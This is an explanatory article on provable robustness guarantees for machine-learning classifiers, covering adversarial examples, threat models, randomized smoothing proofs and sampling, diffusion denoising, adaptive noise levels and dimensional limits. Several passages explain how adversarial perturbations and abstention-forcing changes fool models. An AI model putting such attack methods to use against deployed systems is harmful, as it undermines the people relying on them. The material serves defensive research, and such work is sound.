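# Provable security guarantees for machine learning: randomized smoothing, differential privacy and formal verification, and their limits

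## What does a provable guarantee about a learned model say?

A training algorithm fits a machine learning model, most often a neural network, to example data, and developers then test the model on examples they held back. These tests show how the model behaves on the cases tried. For some properties, researchers can also prove a statement about the model that covers every case in a stated set, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Such a statement is called a provable guarantee. Most provable guarantees come from one of three methods. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote among the model's predictions. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning about the network itself. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training record can influence the finished model.

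### A classifier and its scores

Much of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple fixed function to the results. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer outputs one score per category, and the classifier returns the category with the highest score.

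The rest of this section uses a toy example, a greyscale image with two rows of two pixels. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top pixels are 0.9 and 0.8, and the bottom pixels are 0.3 and 0.2. A very small classifier could use the sum of the top row, 1.7, as its score for "light above" and the sum of the bottom row, 0.5, as its score for "light below". Its output would be "light above", with a margin of 1.2.

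### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers fail with changes that a person could hardly perceive. They found these changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

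A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled a well-known image network by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To explain why such small changes work, they considered a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score moves by about 10.5, though no single pixel looks any different. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel, so a tester who tries only noisy images will tend to miss the problem. Deep networks are not weighted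 sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply, and the quick attack they derived from it worked.

The weakness persists after several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Four commercial or openly released models, including Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to identify the person in 84 to 96% of cases.

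### Measuring a small change

A proof needs an exact meaning for "slightly". The usual way is to treat the image as a list of numbers and set a limit on its distance from the original. Two distances dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|$$

L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. In the four-pixel image, darkening both top pixels by 0.3 and lightening both bottom pixels by 0.3 makes each row add up to 1.1, which is a tie for the classifier. That change has an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and an L2 distance of 0.6. Darkening one top pixel by 0.6 has the same L2 distance and twice the L-infinity distance, but it reduces the margin only to 0.6 rather than to zero.

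At realistic image sizes, the same radius allows very different changes under L2 and L-infinity, so a radius means little unless the distance is named. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an L2 distance of 1, where 1 is the full brightness range of 0 to 255, is enough to change one pixel by 255 or a thousand pixels by 8 each. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values in the colour image by 8, which is an L2 distance of about 12. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that a guarantee at L2 radius r, for an input with d coordinates, covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d. For r = 1 and the same image, that is about two thirds of a single brightness step.

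### Why tests did not settle the matter

Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and at first judged them by running known attacks. A claim that a defence is robust can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, which states what an attacker can change or see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and points out that without them a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

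Defences backed by tests rather than proofs kept failing, even with a clear threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked nine such defences from one leading conference, each under the threat model its designers had chosen, and broke six completely and one partly. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. All seven broken defences had made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. One of them encoded pixel values as strings of zeros and ones. Under its designers' attack, that encoding alone kept 50% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 0%.

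Testing then improved considerably, and by 2020 nearly all authors tried to break their own defences with attacks designed specifically for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, survived the 2018 attacks with its claims intact. But tests alone cannot distinguish a robust model from one that a better attack would break. The defender has to rule out every altered input that might work, because an attacker needs only one, and only a proof can do that. A proof that covers every input within the allowed distance also simplifies the threat model, because the attacker's computing power and knowledge of the network no longer matter.

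### The four parts of a guarantee

For a classifier f and an input x, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write the standard robustness property like this:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon:\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

A provable guarantee about a learned model has four parts: the property, the set of changes allowed, what the guarantee covers, and whether it holds with certainty or with a stated probability. Most misunderstandings come from overlooking one of these parts.

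The property here is that the label stays the same. Any property to be proved has to be written down exactly. Bollig gives other examples: a loan decision that does not depend on the applicant's gender, or a small network that gives the same answers as the large one it replaces. "Classifies dogs as dogs" does not qualify, because nobody can define in symbols which images show a dog.

The formula allows every change within distance ε. A guarantee for the loan decision would allow any change to the sensitive entries of the form, with the rest held fixed. The formula covers only one input x, while other guarantees cover a whole region of inputs, or all datasets that differ in one record.

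A guarantee can be probabilistic in two ways. The method may estimate a quantity by random sampling, so that its conclusion about all allowed changes has a small chance of being false. Or the guarantee may be weaker and cover only typical changes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) distinguishes these relaxed guarantees from classical ones, which cover the worst case for each certified input. Relaxed guarantees protect much less against an attacker, who searches for the rare change that works.

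With the four parts in hand, each of the main methods comes down to a sentence.

Randomized smoothing guarantees that, for a given input, no change shorter than R in L2 distance alters the smoothed classifier's answer, and the procedure that computes R has at most a stated probability of being wrong. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original model, called the base classifier, gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues limited the probability of a false guarantee to 0.1% per input.

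Formal verification proves that a network's outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a given region. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that expresses networks in the proof language Lean, illustrates this with a region bounded in L-infinity distance. The software computes a lower and an upper limit for each class's score over the entire region. If the original class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, the label is the same throughout the region. Checking a finite list of inequalities therefore proves the result for infinitely many inputs, and the conclusion is certain because it doesn't rely on sampling.

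Differential privacy guarantees that adding one record to any training dataset, or removing one from it, changes the probability of any training outcome by no more than a stated amount. The guarantee is about probabilities because private training is deliberately random, but it is a theorem about the training algorithm and needs no estimate from samples.

These guarantees do not substitute for one another. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' scans. DP limits what the trained model can reveal about a patient in the training data, but it does not guarantee that a diagnosis will stay the same if a few pixels of a new scan are altered. Smoothing or verification can provide that guarantee, though the model may still leak the scans it was trained on. The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse because the mathematics of DP can also be used to prove robustness. *Revisiting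 Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to changes in the input image, adding noise when the model makes its prediction. This gives a robustness guarantee but no privacy for anyone in the training data.

### Certificates and what they count

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the prediction is the same everywhere within a stated distance, called the certified radius. For the four-pixel image, changing a pixel moves the margin by at most the size of the change, so if all four pixels change by less than 0.3, the margin of 1.2 cannot reach zero. The certified radius is therefore 0.3 in L-infinity distance, and similar reasoning gives 0.6 in L2. The tie described earlier lies at exactly those distances, so neither radius can be larger. For a deep network, the exact distance to the nearest change of label is usually too hard to compute,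 so methods prove a smaller radius instead.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and nothing in the certificate indicates the alteration. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input and therefore earns a certificate for all of them.

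Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. One of the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and had a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5. That 49% is a success rate on labelled test images and does not guarantee anything about a new photograph, which needs its own certificate and has no label to check the prediction against.

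### Sound, complete, and the gap between two numbers

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds and finds a counterexample to every property that fails. A guarantee requires soundness but not completeness. Exact answers are computationally hard to get for ReLU networks, so many methods give up completeness and sometimes return "unknown".

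They can do this safely because they err in only one direction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The method replaces the exact set of outputs that the network can produce over a region with a larger set that contains it and is easier to describe. If the correct class wins everywhere in the larger set, it also wins everywhere in the exact set. If it loses somewhere in the larger set, the network may never be able to produce that output, so the result is inconclusive.

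The quantity everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. A sound but incomplete method misses some inputs that are in fact robust, so certified accuracy can only be too low. An attack misses some inputs that are in fact vulnerable, so accuracy under known attacks can only be too high. Hence

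$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under known attacks}$$

For smoothing, the left-hand inequality has a small probability of failing because it relies on sampling. "Empirical" robustness normally means the attack-based figure on the right, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), which states both bounds, uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the verified share on the left.

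Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best available attack fools it on 250 of those, and a verifier certifies 500. True robust accuracy is then between 50% and 65%. No attack has worked on the remaining 150 images, but nobody has proved them robust. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound and a tighter verifier would raise the lower bound, even if the model stayed the same.

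## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction?

Analysing a network's internals gets harder as the network grows, and in 2019 no method that relied on this worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It uses only how often the network gives each answer when noise is added to the input.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

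Let η be independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value of an image x. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g built from a base classifier f is then

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is far larger than the changes the guarantee covers. With σ at 0.5 and 150,528 pixel values, the noise has a typical L2 length of about 194, while the certified radii in this section are 3 or less. An attacker who moves the image a short distance barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change much.

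Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the attacker has to go. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class under noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g returns the same class for every change with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The probabilities of all the other classes add up to at most $1-p_A$, so $p_B = 1-p_A$ is always a valid upper bound for the runner-up. The formula then simplifies to the two-class bound, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

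If σ is 0.5 and $p_A$ is at least 0.9, the two-class bound gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If also no other class has a probability above 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73. Earlier proofs, the first of which used mathematics from differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same classifier.

### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. If the attacker shifts x by a change δ of length d, the noisy copies of the altered image form a cloud of the same shape as before, centred a distance d away. We know only that f returns A on at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The proof must therefore cover the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A least often on the shifted cloud among all those that fit this fact.

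The worst classifier must assign label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. To make A's share of the shifted cloud as small as possible, it chooses the points where the ratio of shifted density to original density is lowest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore labels everything A on the side facing away from the shift, up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and everything beyond it B, so the region labelled A is a half-space. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

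From here only one dimension matters. Measured from x along δ, the original cloud is a bell curve centred at 0, so the boundary that leaves a share $p_A$ on the A side sits at $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The shifted cloud is centred at d. Its share on the A side is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. Class A keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which means while the expression in brackets is positive, and that is the condition $d<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

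With more than two classes, the worst case for the runner-up is a half-space on the far side, whose share grows to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$. The top class stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma$ exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma$. Solving for $d$ gives the full formula, $d < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

The radius is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The half-space classifier is a valid base classifier with the stated probabilities, and any shift along δ longer than R changes its smoothed answer.

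The bound is tight for the four-pixel classifier from the previous section because that classifier's decision boundary is flat. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes its margin of 1.2 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of "light above" is Φ(1.2), or about 0.885. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which equals the L2 distance from the input to the decision boundary.

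Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so a smoothed classifier can be robust beyond its certified radius. When Cohen and colleagues attacked one of their smoothed ImageNet classifiers on images with a certificate, they found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. Certifying a larger radius would require information about f beyond the two probabilities.

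### The sampling procedure

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the image, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh and much larger batch, typically 100,000 copies, and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
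4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because if a class won a small sample partly by luck, that same sample would overestimate its probability. A wrong candidate does little harm, since it will almost always fail the test in step 4, and the procedure then abstains.

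Suppose f returns "dog" for 90,300 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then about 0.90, and with σ at 0.5 the procedure returns "dog" with a radius of 0.64. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate by rounding.)

The certified radius is limited even when the classifier assigns every noisy sample to the same class. If that class has true probability p, all n samples agree with probability pⁿ, so the best lower bound on p at a 0.1% error rate is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 samples the bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. For 10,000 samples the cap is about 3.2σ. Certified radii stay small partly because larger ones need many more samples, and partly because of the dimension of the input.

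The procedure can also certify a smaller radius than necessary because it sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$. Bounding each class separately could avoid this, but the usual method divides the permitted error among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which loosens every bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces a way of grouping classes that typically cuts the effective number to between three and five, without extra runs of the network.

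Predicting without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one by a vote over 100 noisy copies. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than R, which cannot alter g's answer but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure usually abstains.

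### Making the base classifier work on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary classifiers don't, because noisy images look very different from the clean ones they were trained on. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. When the base classifier was trained only on clean images, standard smoothing certified the correct class at some radius, however small, for 0.4% of images. Training with noise raised this to 56.5%.

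The older remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to train on noise. They added fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, at the same σ they later used for certification. This works, but it reduces ordinary accuracy, and more noise reduces it further. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Changing σ also means training another network.

The alternative is to remove the noise from the image before classifying it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the proof still holds. The denoisers were the weak point. The researchers had to train them specially, and certified accuracy on ImageNet reached only 33% at radius 0.5.

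Research on image generation soon produced much better denoisers. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, so it is trained to predict clean images from images with Gaussian noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without retraining either.

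The only technical step is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full brightness. At its timestep t, a diffusion model expects an image scaled down by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. The two agree if the noisy image is multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and t is chosen so that

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and the classifier labels the result.

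Using one step instead of the usual hundreds is much faster and also turned out to be more accurate. Each step of the standard process adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original photograph, and the model fills the gap with plausible detail that may belong to another class. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The fresh noise seems to be the problem, not the number of steps. On the small images of CIFAR-10, with σ at 1, one classifier's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.8% when Carlini and colleagues tried a multi-step method that adds no new noise.

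Their experiments also suggest why diffusion models beat purpose-built denoisers. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, a model trained only on that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy, while one trained on the full range of noise levels gave 72.3%.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at five L2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
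| Cohen and colleagues, training on noise (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best of several refined training methods (to early 2022) | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, one-step denoising (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DensePure, voting over denoised copies (2022) | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Single network with diffusion-style training (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |

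One-step denoising raised certified accuracy by 14 percentage points at radius 0.5, but at radius 3 it did worse than the best specially trained networks. Certifying large radii requires heavy noise, which causes the diffusion model to generate content that wasn't in the original input.

*DensePure* (2022) has the highest figures in the table. It uses the same diffusion model and classifier as Carlini and colleagues, but denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for the 40 results. The theorem still applies because f may itself be random. Voting makes the full denoising process usable because the invented details differ from run to run and so tend not to change the majority label. Certification needs thousands of noisy copies per image, and each copy requires 400 runs of the diffusion model.

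The last row of the table comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* by Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), who mainly aimed to reduce that computing time. They trained one network to represent the same image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser. Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies took 1 minute 41 seconds. A reduced version of *DensePure*, with five votes per copy and only 10,000 copies, took 52 minutes on the same hardware.

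Lei and colleagues also re-ran one-step denoising with a smaller classifier, which scores 81% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 89% for the original. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 71.1% to 61.0%. So a good part of the progress since 2019 probably comes from better image classifiers, some of which were also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The rows of the table therefore do not isolate the effect of the smoothing method.

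A recent result from Lin and colleagues does not belong in the table because its figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees. They report 58.2% at radius 0.5 in under 11 seconds per image, using a classifier that never trained on noise. They get $p_A$ from a mathematical approximation of how the network would respond to noise, and draw their samples from that approximation without running the network on noisy images. The confidence bound in step 3 therefore applies to the approximation and not to the smoothed classifier, and the two can differ greatly. By their own measurements, sampling real noisy images certifies 0.4% of images for a classifier trained without noise, while the approximation certifies 67%. If the approximate probabilities were close to the true ones, ordinary sampling would have certified a similar share.

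### Choosing the noise level for each image

A row in the table can combine results from several classifiers, because researchers usually report the result from the best noise level at each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 comes from a classifier with σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at radius 1 because that radius is beyond its sampling cap. With σ = 1, the same system certifies 29.5% at radius 2 but only 50% at radius 0.5. Anyone deploying a smoothed classifier has to choose one σ for all images, even though the best σ varies a lot from image to image.

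Choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the proof. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the certificate compares the original and altered images under the same noise distribution. If σ depends on the input, altering the image may also change σ, producing a different classifier that the certificate does not cover. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a noise level for each region of inputs as test images arrived, which made each answer depend on the images before it.

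Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ need not be the same everywhere, only throughout the region being certified. Suppose the rule that picks σ makes the same choice for every image within distance $R_\sigma$ of x, and the ordinary theorem with that σ gives a radius $R_c$. Then the prediction is the same for every change up to

$$R=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c)$$

Within that distance the noise level never changes, so the same fixed-noise classifier handles every altered image. Suppose each class has the score $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where p is its probability under noise. As long as σ stays fixed, moving the image by a distance d changes any class's score by at most d. The top class's score can fall by at most d and another class's score can rise by at most d, so an attacker must move the image by at least half the gap between them to change the answer. This derivation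 gives the same radius as the original one.

The method must still prove that the choice of σ is stable. Sun and colleagues treat this choice as another classification task, with the permitted noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1 for CIFAR-10) as the classes, and solve it by smoothing too. A first network, the variance estimator, classifies noisy copies of the image at a fixed noise level, and a vote over its outputs gives both σ and $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed classifier, built with one-step diffusion denoising, then uses the chosen σ to label the image and gives $R_c$.

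Either certificate can be wrong through bad luck, so each is allowed an error rate of 0.05%, half of the total 0.1%. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 0.1%, even if the two errors are related. The stricter confidence level barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first measured which σ gave the largest radius for each training image, which took 42 hours on 128 GPUs for ImageNet. How much a wrong choice matters depends on the image. If the three noise levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, only the second works, but if they give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the choice hardly matters. The training target therefore gives each noise level partial credit according to its radius. An extra training term rewards stable choices, because otherwise $R_\sigma$ is often the smaller radius and limits the result.

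On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 24.7% at radius 1. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that also adapts the noise to the image, certified 39.2% and 21.3%. The improvements of 15.6% and 15.7% given in the paper are relative; the absolute gains are about 6 and 3 percentage points. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

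The ImageNet results include a comparison with fixed noise levels:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual system does better than Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and clearly worse at 2. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the dual system, even though the fixed-noise classifiers had no fine-tuning and the dual one did, so a user who knows in advance which radius matters is better off with a fixed σ. The dual system's advantage is that it covers the whole range. It comes within about four points of σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5 and still certifies 17% of images at radius 2, where σ = 0.5 certifies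 none.

A finer choice of noise levels does not close the gap. When Sun and colleagues added a fourth level, 0.75, to the three used for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.3% to 35.0% in a version without fine-tuning. They suspect that extra levels make it harder for the estimator to pick the right one and to keep its choice stable over a large enough distance.

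## Why do smoothing certificates stay small?

The best smoothed classifier in the previous section certifies about a quarter of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 3. Even that radius is tiny in L-infinity distance, the most common measure in work on attacks, because an L2 radius of r covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values.

For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so an L2 radius of 3 converts to an L∞ radius of about 2/255. Certifying 8/255, a common limit in attack experiments, would require an L2 radius of about 12. Since 100,000 noisy copies cap the radius at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and the network would still have to give the same answer on every copy. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.7.

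### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would work as well for other distances as Gaussian noise does for L2. In 2020 three groups showed that this fails for every Lp distance with p above 2. The Lp distance of a change δ is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

which gives L2 at p = 2 and approaches L-infinity as p grows.

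Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest $L_p$ radius certifiable from the class probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$ as the number of pixel values d grows, which is 1/√d for L-infinity. The proof assumes that the noise on each pixel value is drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ.

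Their proof needs only one awkward classifier. Take two classes and an attacker who raises every pixel value by ε. Let S be the sum of the d noise values. Because independent values partly cancel, S has a standard deviation of only σ√d. Suppose the base classifier adds up all the changes to the image, noise included, and returns A if the total is below a threshold s and B otherwise, with s set so that A has probability $p_A$ on the original image. The attack adds εd to the total. Once εd exceeds s, the total is above the threshold more than half the time and the smoothed answer becomes B, so no valid L-infinity radius can exceed s/d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, bounds s:

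$$1-p_A=\Pr[S\ge s]\le\frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_\infty\le\frac{s}{d}\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p_A)}}$$

The attack's effect on the total grows with d, while the noise in the total grows only with √d.

With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9 on ImageNet, this bound is 0.73/255 and Gaussian noise achieves 0.42/255, so a better choice of independent noise could not double the radius. The bound is looser when $p_A$ is close to 1. For a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter bound that stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise with the same σ can guarantee a radius of at most 0.003/255 for all classifiers.

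Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require only that one noise distribution protect every possible base classifier wherever the top class leads by more than a fixed gap. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the noise variance on at least 99% of the pixels must then grow in proportion to d. Pixel values stay between 0 and 255, so at high enough resolution the noise obscures the image. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the L2 radius by √d is close to the best smoothing can do for L-infinity.

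*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general of the three results, which even lets the noise vary freely from one input to another. It assumes a weak condition on accuracy, namely that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different probabilities under noise. Otherwise smoothing would make the two inputs indistinguishable. Under this condition, a certificate that relies only on $p_A$ cannot have a radius larger than a constant times $d^{1/p-1/2}$ for p above 2, or larger than a constant for L1 and L2. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it limits how the radius scales with dimension but gives no figure for a particular image size.

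The choice of noise does matter below p = 2. For L1 distance, which is the sum of all the changes, Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 4 from 14% with Laplace noise to 25% with uniform noise.

### More noise, less accuracy

The Gaussian radius is proportional to σ, so adding noise is a natural way to increase it. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts that Cohen and colleagues expected larger images to tolerate more noise. If we double an image's width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the L2 radius can both double. But √d doubles too, so the L-infinity radius, which is the L2 radius divided by √d, does not change.

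At a fixed resolution, more noise eventually destroys the information the classifier needs. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained at the noise level used for smoothing. Misclassified images count as radius 0 in the fourth column.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class (%) | Accuracy, best class (%) | Mean L2 radius, all images | Mean L2 radius, correct images |
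|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As σ increases, the images that are still classified correctly get larger certificates, but there are fewer of them, and the average certificate over all images peaks at around 0.5. The loss of accuracy also varies widely between classes. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while the best class still scored about 70%.

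Mohapatra and colleagues explain this imbalance geometrically. Suppose the base classifier assigns a class to a ball of radius R in pixel space and to nothing outside it. In d dimensions, noise moves even the image at the centre by about σ√d. Once that distance exceeds R, most noisy copies land outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never predicts the class. With R = 1 and two classes, this happens at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty. Smoothing doesn't shrink a class with a flat boundary, so it favours spread-out classes over compact ones.

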